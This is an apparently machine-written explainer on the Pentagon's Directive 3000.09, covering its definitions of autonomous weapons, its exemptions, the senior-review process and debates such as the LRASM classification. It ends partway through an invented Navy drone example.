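# DoD Directive 3000.09 and the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard for autonomous weapons

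## What is Directive 3000.09, and why was it written?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomy in weapons, meaning missiles, drones and air defences that carry out part of an attack without a person directing each step. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version in November 2012, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), or the 2012 text. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, approved its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or the 2023 text. Both versions require designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that neither defines. Both also require three top officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, which means putting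 them into operational use.

### An order from the department to itself

The Pentagon sets out its internal rules in documents called issuances. The Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances Website* lists five kinds: directives, instructions, manuals, directive-type memorandums and administrative instructions. They codify policy, assign responsibilities, delegate authority and set procedures for carrying out federal law and presidential orders. According to the department's *5025 01 Change Summary*, a guide to revisions in the rules for issuances, directives are where the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, the department's two highest civilians, establishes policy. Lawyers check draft issuances, and any that fail go back for rework.

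A statute needs Congress and a treaty needs other states, but Directive 3000.09 needed only Carter's signature and later Hicks's, and a future secretary or deputy can rewrite it in the same way. The department also writes its own rules for issuances, which it reissued in January 2026 as the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026). ("Department of War" has been a second name for the Department of Defense since an executive order of September 2025, so recent documents use both.) The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that Congress has since required the department to notify it of changes to Directive 3000.09, but Congress does not write the directive itself.

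The directive is binding on every component of the Department of Defense, including the Office of the Secretary, the military departments, the Joint Staff, and the combatant commands that run operations. For example, if a new use or modification of an exempt weapon would require senior approval, a combatant commander must make sure that approval is obtained first. The directive affects a drone manufacturer only indirectly, because its customer has to comply.

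As first published, the 2012 directive would expire on 21 November 2022 unless officials reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years. The version amended in 2017 no longer contains that clause. Still, when the department announced the 2023 update in a press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09*, it gave its own deadlines for reissuing directives as one reason, along with a decade of changes in the department and the world. The 2023 directive is also valid only for a limited period, as the advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out soon after its release.

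### Autonomy before the policy

Weapons with considerable autonomy existed long before 2012. With a "fire and forget" homing missile, for example, the shooter picks a target, launches, and has no further part in the attack. Some of these missiles lock on only after launch. The missile flies towards the target's expected position, switches on the sensor in its nose (the seeker), and steers towards a suitable object within the area the seeker covers, which engineers call the acquisition basket. The missile cannot distinguish the intended tank from a similar one beside it, so the shooter has to aim and time the launch to make the intended target, as nearly as possible, the only candidate in the basket.

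Air defences went further. Aegis, the combat system on US Navy ships, and Patriot, the Army's air and missile defence system, both have modes with varying levels of autonomy, as Paul Scharre noted in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The military case for an automatic mode is strongest against what both versions of the directive call "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which missiles arrive too fast, or too many at once, for a crew to approve every shot. From the early 1990s Israel also had the Harpy, a drone that could detect and destroy enemy radars. It was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's later definition, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an analysis in the national security law journal Just Security.

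The Pentagon was writing rules for real weapons, and not all the advice it received was cautious. In the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the department, urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists' report on the new directive that November. One attraction of autonomy, which the Congressional Research Service still cites, is that a weapon can keep fighting on its own where an enemy has jammed or degraded communications. But jamming also prevents the operator from calling the weapon back.

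The provisions that Carter signed in 2012 give a fair idea of the problems the drafters had in mind. Armed drones carrying semi-autonomous weapons had to be designed so that they would not select new targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators. If an attack ran longer than the commander intended, the weapon had to break off or seek further input from an operator. Designers also had to guard against someone else taking control of the weapon. Much of the document dealt with the bureaucratic question of who, among the department's many offices, could approve a weapon that selects its own targets.

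Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original directive. He later became director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and his 2023 commentary goes through the new version paragraph by paragraph. He may not be a neutral judge of the new version, since it succeeds his own work. He describes the directive in modest terms, saying that at its core it gives the department's components guidance on what they need to do about autonomy in weapons.

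### The stated aim

Both versions open with a statement of purpose, worded identically on the main point. Besides setting policy and assigning responsibilities, the directive gives guidelines that aim to "minimize the probability and consequences" of any failure that might cause an unintended engagement. The directive uses both "failures" and "unintended engagements" in specific senses.

The directive defines a failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability of the system to perform as its designers intended. The causes listed in its glossary include human error, poor interaction between operator and machine, software mistakes, lost communications, cyberattack, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, decoys, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A weapon whose electronics work perfectly can therefore still fail under this definition if an enemy fools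 it or its crew misunderstands which mode it is in.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders that tell forces when and against whom they may use force) and the commander's intent would permit. An air-defence battery shooting down a friendly aircraft and a missile hitting a fishing boat instead of a warship would both be clear cases. Because the definition depends on what the people in charge intended, a lawful strike on the target a commander chose is not an unintended engagement, even if the decision to strike proves terrible.

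The 2023 text clarifies the aim by explaining "minimize". Minimising failure means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A safety engineer would think about a dangerous but useful machine in the same way. This approach does not address the objection, common among campaigners, that a machine should not take such decisions however reliable it is. Human Rights Watch accepted that the 2023 text showed the department was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but still called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns the weapons raise. Much of that disagreement is about what the policy should have been for.

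### Who selects the target

The rest of the policy depends on a few definitions. An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The 2023 text defines selecting a target as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement, while the 2012 text referred to determining that a target "is to be engaged". The Harpy is a familiar example of an autonomous weapon system. A person decides to launch it and where to send it, but nobody chooses the particular radar it will hit.

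An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* selects and engages targets in the same way, but its design lets an operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The weapon fires unless the operator intervenes. Scharre's example is Aegis in an automatic mode, which picks out incoming missiles and fires at them while sailors watch and can halt it. The directive's glossary defines the supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon. Writers on the subject, however, often say that a supervised weapon has a human "on the loop" and an unsupervised one has a human "out of the loop", and the Congressional Research Service presents these as contrasting categories.

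A *semi-autonomous weapon system*, which has a human "in the loop", is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The glossary includes fire-and-forget missiles in this category. The system may find and track potential targets, identify them, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot, and steer the munition on its final approach. It remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

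None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence. As the Congressional Research Service observes, they depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. The Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, probably counts as autonomous. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine sent quadcopter drones against airfields deep inside Russia. By Just Security's account, those drones carried enough AI to correct their course after losing the radio link, identify and rank targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact without a command. Operators had chosen the final target groups on their screens, however, so Just Security uses the drones as an example of a semi-autonomous weapon.

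The line between the two categories is less clear than their definitions suggest, partly because of the phrase "specific target group". The 2023 text explains it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla of ships. Just Security infers from these examples that a category like "any armoured vehicle" might be too broad, and the glossary explicitly excludes both general classes of targets and specific types, such as one model of tank. It is less clear what happens when a group qualifies at first but then breaks up. Just Security imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The glossary does not settle whether the drones may then hunt them down one by one. An operator did select the formation, but it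 no longer exists as one, and a drone searching for single tanks would have to determine on its own which ones had belonged to it.

Another difficulty is that a weapon may meet the definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous. It is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if its makers or users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final call on each potential target. On that account, as Just Security points out, users operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one, partly because of its design and partly because of standard procedure.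 Under the 2023 text, any weapon with an intended autonomous mode counts as autonomous when officials decide whether it needs senior approval. But the classification still depends heavily on intention, which an outsider cannot determine from the hardware. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. Some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 had operated with full autonomy. Its manufacturer disputes this, saying that a human operator is meant to carry out its strike missions.

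A newer criticism is that the definitions focus too narrowly on the drone or munition that carries out the strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The criticism has some merit, because a definition based on who selects the target is harder to apply when the selection happens in a command network far from the weapon.

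### From 2012 to 2026

- 21 November 2012: Carter signs the 2012 text.
- 8 May 2017: The department publishes an amended version. Its own summary describes the changes as administrative, a matter of updating organisational titles and references.
- 25 January 2023: The 2023 text takes effect. Scharre calls it the first major update of the policy since 2012. In Human Rights Watch's judgment it revises the original without radically changing it.
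- 5 June 2026: In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump orders the Secretary of War to issue an update within 90 days and to have the directive reviewed every year after that.

Hicks kept the phrase about human judgment as Carter had signed it, and people have interpreted it very differently. The Congressional Research Service says US policy prohibits neither the development nor the use of weapons that kill without a human decision, though a number of news reports have described the policy as a ban on them. If the Service is right, the directive might keep a weapon from starting or widening a fight that nobody ordered, or it might only settle which officials have to sign off before the weapon goes into service.

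## Which weapons need senior approval, and which are exempt?

Under the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive, an autonomous weapon system needs senior review by default, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking military officer, take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. A weapon does not need senior review if its intended use falls into one of four exempt classes, or if the directive does not apply to it at all.

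### What the directive does not cover

The 2023 text applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design through to use in combat, whether or not the force they apply is lethal. It does not apply to:

- cyberspace capabilities, however autonomous
- unarmed platforms, with or without people aboard
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided or wire-guided ones
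- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Most of these exclusions are easy to explain. An unguided shell goes where the gun points it. A laser-guided bomb flies to a spot that a pilot or a soldier on the ground marks with a laser, so a person is in effect steering it. The directive does not apply to an unarmed surveillance drone, even if it navigates and searches by itself.

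Mines are a more awkward case because nobody is in the loop when one goes off. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) explains why people generally leave them out of this debate. A mine is simple enough to be predictable, it stays put, and the people who laid it know where it is even if they cannot know what will set it off. This reasoning does not fit the encapsulated torpedo mine, which releases a torpedo to track a nearby target when a ship passes. Scharre and Horowitz consider it arguably closer to a drone that hunts for its own targets. The 2023 text excludes "mines" without qualification but covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, and a torpedo mine could be both.

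The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and it refers readers to the department's dictionary of military terms for the definition of "weapon system". By 2026, people openly disagreed over whether targeting software should count as a weapon system.

### The four exemptions

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart of yes-or-no questions for the weapons it covers. A weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process if it fits any of the four exemptions, or if it does not differ substantially from a weapon that has already passed senior review. Otherwise it goes to the three officials, and if they refuse, the chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

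| Exempt class | Operator's role | Permitted targets | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode | Selects the targets | People or materiel | Attack or defence |
| Autonomous weapons defending crewed platforms and staffed installations | Supervises and can stop the weapon | Materiel only | Local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks |
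| Autonomous weapons defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels | Supervises and can stop the weapon | Materiel only | Defence of vehicles and vessels on operational deployment |
| Autonomous weapons using non-lethal, non-kinetic force | No supervision required | Materiel only | Any use consistent with the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons |

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is by far the broadest, because it is not limited to defence or to materiel targets. It covers weapons used to kill a person whom an operator has chosen.

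"Materiel" means equipment as opposed to people, but Scharre's examples include aircraft and vehicles as well as rockets and missiles. The restriction therefore rules out weapons that target people as such, but a target may still have people inside, as an aircraft usually does.

A supervised weapon defending a crewed ship or a staffed base is exempt from senior review only if it is intercepting a time-critical or saturation attack. As Scharre noticed, the exemption for supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels lacks that condition. On the wording alone, a supervised gun on an uncrewed boat would be exempt even if it fired automatically at a slowly approaching vessel to defend the boat. A later section considers what that could mean in a crisis.

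Neither exemption requires the weapon to be near the people supervising it. In a networked defence, the launcher may be far from the base it protects. That distance makes it harder for operators to physically disable a weapon that malfunctions or is compromised by a cyberattack. Scharre and Horowitz treated such physical access as an important safeguard for the defensive systems that at least 30 countries operated or were developing in 2015.

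The Department of Defense's 2012 text gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of non-lethal, non-kinetic force. A jammer that finds and disrupts enemy radars without an operator's help would plausibly qualify.

An exempt weapon still has to comply with the rest of the directive. Its design must allow for appropriate levels of human judgment. It must undergo a legal review and, however the department buys it, realistic testing. It must keep an attack within the time and area its commander intended. Its controls must be understandable to operators, who must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The exemption only spares the weapon's sponsors from having to convince three senior officials outside their own service that they have met the standard.

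The military department or agency developing a weapon makes the first judgement about whether it is exempt, and is responsible for submitting it for senior review if it is not. It can ask a working group of officials from across the Pentagon for advice. The 2023 text also calls for acquisition rules that require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre describes this as creating a box to tick, so that nobody can forget to ask whether a weapon needs review. But the record is useful only if the people who make it classify the weapon correctly.

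### Classifying five weapons

Warships carry close-in guns to shoot down missiles that get past their other defences. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes one of them, the Phalanx, as an enormous Gatling gun with an algorithm that an operator can switch on when too many missiles are coming in. In that mode it is an autonomous weapon, because it selects and engages targets without further help. It is also operator-supervised, since sailors can watch it and stop it. This supervised use is exempt from senior approval because the gun targets missiles, protects a ship with people aboard, and responds to attacks that leave no time to approve each engagement. The Navy would need senior approval to have the same gun fire automatically at people on a quayside.

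A fire-and-forget missile is usually semi-autonomous, even though no one supervises it after launch. Scharre and Horowitz describe a pilot attacking an aircraft too far away to see. A computer presents a possible target, and the pilot considers its speed, altitude and response to an electronic identification signal before deciding to fire. The pilot has therefore selected the target, even if the missile locks on only after launch. The classification depends on how the pilot aims and times the shot as well as on the missile. A pilot who fired the same missile into a patch of sky, hoping an enemy aircraft might be there, would not have selected a target.

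A loitering munition circles over an area while it searches for a target. If an operator sets one to destroy any tank of a particular model, the weapon is autonomous, because the operator has chosen the model and the area but no individual tank or formation. None of the exemptions applies, because the weapon is used offensively and its force is lethal. It needs senior review even if an operator watches a video feed throughout and can call off each attack, since supervision exempts a weapon only when it is used for certain kinds of defence. The US military experimented with a similar tank-hunting weapon, the low-cost autonomous attack system (LOCAAS), but never deployed it.

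The difference between the last two weapons may depend less on their sophistication than on how long and how widely they can search. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that use similar sensors to home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile, which is semi-autonomous, has a range of 90 kilometres and stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless someone fires it at a known radar. The Harpy, which is autonomous, can fly 500 kilometres and stay up for more than two and a half hours, so its operator can launch it with no particular radar in mind.

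A small drone that homes in on a target its operator picked is semi-autonomous, like the pilot's missile. If the operator marks a truck on a screen and jamming then cuts the radio link, the drone is still exempt as it follows the truck, even though nobody can now stop it, because it is only tracking and steering. But if the truck disappears under some trees and the drone picks out a different truck, it has made a selection that the exemption leaves to the operator. A drone designed to do that would be an autonomous weapon.

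An armed drone with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes normally needs senior review, even if its operators expect to use the semi-autonomous mode nearly all the time. Adding an autonomous mode later, for instance through a software update, would also require review, because it would count as modifying a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The exemptions for supervised defence still apply, although Scharre writes that any weapon with an autonomous mode must undergo review. An Aegis ship that uses its automatic mode only against incoming missiles should therefore not need senior approval for that mode, but a drone whose autonomous mode searches for targets on the ground should.

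### Why a type of tank is not a target group

The loitering munition would have been semi-autonomous if its operator had sent it against a "specific target group", such as a particular formation, instead of a type of tank. Scharre considers the definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification in the 2023 text because it directly affects which weapons count as autonomous.

A commander who chooses a formation has information about certain vehicles in a certain place, and can consider whether there is a village nearby, whether the vehicles are really the enemy's, and whether destroying them is worth the risk. A commander who chooses only a model of tank can consider these questions for the search area in general, but can't answer them for a tank that nobody has found yet, which might be in a field or beside a hospital. Which tank is attacked, and where, then depends on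 the weapon or on chance.

Within a properly selected group of targets, though, the weapon may make many of the choices itself. Scharre's think tank, CNAS (2021), gives the example of an Army missile designed to carry six smaller guided munitions up to 190 miles and release them over enemy armour. Each munition would search for a vehicle and attack it. The operator would have selected the group of vehicles, but would not know which munition would hit which tank, or perhaps which tanks would survive.

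The directive doesn't limit the size of such a group or how long a selection remains valid. The general duty to keep an attack within the time and area the commander intended helps somewhat, but it doesn't settle a case Just Security raises, in which a tank formation scatters before a drone swarm arrives. Just Security adds that if the swarm attacked the separate tanks and broke the law of war in doing so, it would be unclear whether anyone could hold the commander responsible on the basis of having approved the original target.

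### The anti-ship missile and the "semi-autonomous" loophole

The physicist Mark Gubrud (2015) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the category of semi-autonomous weapons was a loophole. He pointed out that a semi-autonomous weapon may have every technical ability of a fully autonomous one, apart from selecting the target. The operator can also select the target before the weapon starts searching, and so in effect send it on a hunting mission.

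Gubrud's main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM). A video from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, showed the missile avoiding unexpected threats, looking for an enemy fleet, picking out one ship from among several and planning its final approach, all without contact with a person. In December 2013 Gubrud asked Pentagon officials whether the missile was an autonomous weapon, but got no answer. John Markoff, a New York Times reporter, later confirmed that the Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous, so it did not need senior review.

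The official descriptions do not fully remove the doubt. DARPA (2013), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced that the programme sought to develop an "autonomous" missile, but a later DARPA page called it "semi-autonomous". The agency may have used the first word loosely, so the change alone proves little. The Navy's description is more informative. According to the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) page *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, the missile's "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" let it find specific targets from less precise information about their location. In other words, someone selects the ship, and the missile has to identify it among the objects in front of it.

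Gubrud considers that last step a decision about whom to attack. The missile receives radar and infrared signals, which vary with the weather, the angle of approach and the enemy's countermeasures. Its computers compare these signals with stored data and score how well a ship matches. If the score passes a threshold, the missile attacks. The threshold cannot require complete certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. So even if a person selected a particular warship, an algorithm determines whether the ship ahead is that warship or a cruise liner.

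Scharre and Horowitz had already answered an earlier version of this objection. In their view, the test is whether a person has decided to attack a specific target. If so, better recognition software can help the missile carry out that decision and make it less likely to hit the wrong ship. They also pointed out that a broader definition would cover weapons from the Second World War. The German Wren torpedo ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. If homing on a target counts as selecting it, autonomous weapons have existed for more than 70 years, and the current alarm about them is hard to explain.

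Gubrud accepted the implication about old weapons. He proposed calling any weapon autonomous if it operates without further human intervention, then listing the ones a treaty would still allow. He would have banned both LRASM and LOCAAS. He would classify a homing missile as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, even when it works correctly and hits the intended ship.

The Wren is a good counterexample to the claim that every homing weapon selects its own targets, but it is weaker support for calling LRASM semi-autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz's argument about guided munitions relies heavily on physical limits. The weapon flies briefly, senses little, and is useless unless a target is close to where the operator aimed it. A missile that can search for a ship and distinguish it from others nearby has fewer such limits, so its classification depends more on what the operator knew and ordered.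 "Semi-autonomous" is a fair description if the operator has identified one destroyer and has good reason to expect it in the area, but not if the order amounts to sinking whichever destroyer turns up.

The 2023 text closes part of the loophole by preventing the Pentagon from treating a mere type of ship as the operator's selection. Part of it remains because selecting a target means identifying it for engagement, and a semi-autonomous weapon is also allowed to identify potential targets. LRASM's defenders can say that the operator identifies targets for engagement while the missile identifies potential targets, but the two may be hard to tell apart in a crowded stretch of sea. Gubrud went too far in writing that semi-autonomous weapons had a green light for immediate development and use. They avoid the senior review, but still have to pass testing and legal review.

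### Is targeting software part of the weapon?

The argument over LRASM was about what happens after launch. By 2026, much of the debate had moved to the software that helps commanders find and choose targets before launch. CSIS proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that directs other weapons. It bases this proposal on the directive's own test of who selects the target. If a command network selects the targets and assigns a drone to each, inspecting only the drone will miss the target selection.

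CSIS wants the United States to build such networks quickly, and cites Ukraine's Delta as a model. Delta is battlefield software that combines feeds from drones, satellites and other sensors, and helps units coordinate their drones. CSIS claims that software of this kind will soon select and attack targets without people, but does not claim that Delta does so already.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser, take the opposite view in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026. They distinguish between the stages of deciding to begin an operation, choosing targets, and using a weapon against a target. They place AI that recommends targets in the second stage and do not regard it as a weapon system. People consider its recommendations and pass approved targets to operators, whose weapons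 may or may not be autonomous.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Horowitz and Scharre themselves wrote in 2015 that a weapon system includes the sensor, the targeting process and the communications links needed for an attack, even when these are spread over several platforms. By that description, software that sent targets straight to a drone with no person in between would be part of the weapon, and the whole system would be autonomous. CSIS's formal definition requires the ability to engage targets without further intervention, which a program that only lists recommendations does not have. The remaining dispute is about software between these two cases, where a person approves each target but may have too little time or information to disagree. Horowitz and Kahn's distinction is sound as long as that approval is a real decision.

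Just Security adds that it is unclear how the directive's definitions would apply to "agentic" software, meaning AI that carries out several steps towards a goal with little prompting. The company Scale AI has described agents that would plan, test and execute actions and offer commanders courses of action. An agent that drafts a plan looks like a staff officer's tool, but one that also carries out the plan could be selecting and engaging targets. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon categorize such systems according to the context in which forces use them.

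The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 NDAA would have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that supports or materially influences decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That includes software for planning operations, developing targets, matching weapons to targets and recommending attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" and noted that the Pentagon had used a lot of AI for strike planning in the war in Iran. In conventional planning, he argued, many specialists check one another's work, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI system arrived at its plan. The change would bring target-recommending software under the directive without first settling whether it is a weapon. But as the magazine describes it, the provision calls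 for guidelines and would not by itself send the software to the three officials who review autonomous weapons.

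## What does the senior review check, and how often has it been used?

Under the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive, a weapon that fits none of the exemptions must pass two reviews, each requiring approval from three senior officials. Any one of them can stop a weapon, and the directive sets no deadline for their decisions. Two of the officials take part in both reviews. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, whose office handles buying and upkeep, in the second. Scharre explains that a single under secretary did both jobs and took part in both reviews until the department split the post in 2018.

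By May 2022, nine and a half years after Carter signed the directive, no weapon had gone through the senior review. Since 2023 the Pentagon has declined to say whether any has.

### When the reviews happen

For the largest programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to move from reducing technical risk to engineering the version that troops will use. For smaller ones, it begins after the preliminary design review, in which engineers check a first full design against its requirements.

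Research, prototyping and early experiments come before that point and need no senior approval, so a laboratory may build an autonomous weapon and fire it on a range without consulting any of the three officials. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists the belief that such work needs approval among the myths that hold the Pentagon back. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, so he should know what the drafters meant. In early 2023 even the most advanced American programmes were still experimental, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). Its examples were the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with piloted ones, and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships.

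Fielding a weapon includes making it available for operational use, however the department acquired it. A prototype therefore needs approval before a unit takes it to war, even if it never went through an ordinary purchasing programme. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so a trial in a combat zone could be hard to classify. If a service buys a finished drone from a company and develops nothing itself, the drone seems to need only the second review, because the directive requires both reviews for weapons that the department will develop and then field.

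### The working group

A service sends its request to the Under Secretary for Policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The 2012 text had no equivalent instruction. Scharre told Breaking Defense that under the old directive it wasn't clear whom to talk to or how to start a review.

The 2023 text also created the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group to do the staff work. Its members come from:

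- the offices of the three under secretaries
- the department's General Counsel
- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer
- the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions
- the Joint Staff, including the Chairman's legal counsel

The Under Secretary for Policy assigns the group's chair. Only federal employees and active-duty service members may be members, so contractors selling drones cannot join.

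The group advises the three officials during a review but makes no decisions itself. Before a review, it can tell a service whether a weapon needs one and what problems are likely to come up. Horowitz called it "essentially a clearing house", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The same people may advise a programme and then help to judge it, which is slightly awkward, but the early advice is still worth having because a design is much cheaper to change than a finished weapon. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, thought the group useful because the issues are so technical and vary so much between weapons, but he added that a lot would depend on who its members were.

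### Seven findings at each stage

The officials have to verify seven things before formal development and another seven before fielding. The two lists overlap without matching.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | A design with the features that commanders and operators need to exercise it | A demonstration that equipment, doctrine and training allow it, along with careful and lawful use |
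| Time and area of an attack | A design that keeps to the commander's intentions, and otherwise breaks off or seeks operator input | No separate finding |
| Risk to non-targets | A design and concept of use that account for it | No separate finding |
| Failure, tampering and cyberattack | A design that minimises the probability and consequences of failure | Working protections, plus monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
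| Testing | Plans for realistic tests | Tests that assess performance, and a demonstration of rapid reprogramming |
| Training and doctrine | No separate finding | Adequate material, in use and under periodic review |
| Controls | No separate finding | Controls that trained operators readily understand, with clear feedback and on-off procedures |
| AI principles, if the weapon uses AI | Plans for consistency with the department's principles and strategy | Deployment and use that will be consistent with them |
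| Law | A completed preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

Before formal development, the findings on testing and on AI principles require only plans. The findings on human judgment, time and area, non-targets and failure concern the design, which may then exist mostly in drawings and a few prototypes. Only the preliminary legal review must be finished. This is reasonable enough, since nobody can show how a weapon performs before building it, but it means the first approval depends largely on trusting the engineers to deliver what they have planned.

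The second list requires much more evidence. The service must have demonstrated that people can exercise appropriate judgment with the weapon, using the real controls and training, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Training, doctrine, monitoring, and protections against tampering and cyberattack must also be in place by then.

The requirement for the tests themselves is looser. They must assess reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, including enemy action, in keeping with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, but the list sets no pass mark. A service could meet the requirement with thorough trials in which the weapon performed moderately well, and the three officials would have to decide whether that was good enough. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of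 risk and reliability, which may help them decide.

Before development, the officials check that the *design* keeps attacks within the intended time and area and accounts for risks to non-targets. It is also odd that no item on their list before fielding has them confirm that the finished weapon does either. Elsewhere the directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" about time and area, so a weapon that left its zone in trials should still fail that requirement, but it would have been simple to include these checks on the list.

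At both stages, the finding on AI principles depends on a prediction about how people will use the weapon. Evidence from outside the review suggests that officials shouldn't assume this use will follow the principles. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials who worked on 10 of the Pentagon's AI weapons and tools. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of them said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although monitoring is one of the things senior reviewers must verify before an autonomous weapon is fielded. The division that helps to teach the responsible-AI guidelines had filled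 only three of its 10 authorised posts by February. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and NPR does not connect any of them with the senior review.

Horowitz describes the reviews as using "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist". He points out that an autonomous weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail, but so would any other weapon. Most of the findings would indeed be familiar to the builder of an ordinary missile. But the officials may have more discretion than a checklist would give them. The directive has them "consider" weapons for approval, and the working group helps them weigh the full range of the department's interests. An under secretary could probably refuse a weapon that met all seven findings if, for example, an important ally objected to hosting it. The Pentagon has not published a decision that would show how the officials interpret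 their powers.

### An invented drone in the two reviews

Suppose the Navy wants a drone that attacks missile boats. A ship's crew draws a box on a chart, sets a time limit and launches the drone, which has no radio link after launch. It searches the box, compares its camera and radar data with stored profiles of two classes of enemy boat, and dives on the first good match. Like the loitering munition sent against a particular model of tank, it is an autonomous weapon that doesn't qualify for any exemption from the senior review.

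Navy engineers build a few prototypes and test them by sinking old hulls, which doesn't require senior approval. The programme office still consults the working group, which confirms that the drone will need review and warns that the officials will ask about fishing boats.

After the preliminary design review, the Navy submits its request. To show that the design leaves room for human judgment, it presents planning software that displays recent shipping traffic inside the box before an officer can authorise a launch. The drone has no radio and can't ask the operator for further input, so the Navy shows that it will ditch in the sea when it reaches its time or area limit. The risk to fishing boats depends on both the design and the concept of use. The drone's matching threshold is high, and crews will have orders to launch only if a patrol aircraft has surveyed the box within the past hour.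 Engineers describe the safeguards against tampering. The Navy also supplies a plan for trials with decoys, jamming, rough seas and civilian traffic, a plan for following the AI principles, and a preliminary opinion from its lawyers.

The three officials approve. At this point the drone may never have had to tell a missile boat from a trawler in bad weather.

Three years later the Navy comes back with the finished weapon. Crews have planned dozens of simulated attacks and several times called off the launch after checking the traffic display, which is fair evidence that the system lets people exercise judgment. In one trial the drone dived on a barge whose crane resembled a missile launcher. Engineers found the fault and loaded corrected software within two days, so the Navy can also show that it can reprogram the drone quickly. The manuals are ready, crews understand the controls, a team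 will monitor data from the fleet, and the lawyers have finished their review.

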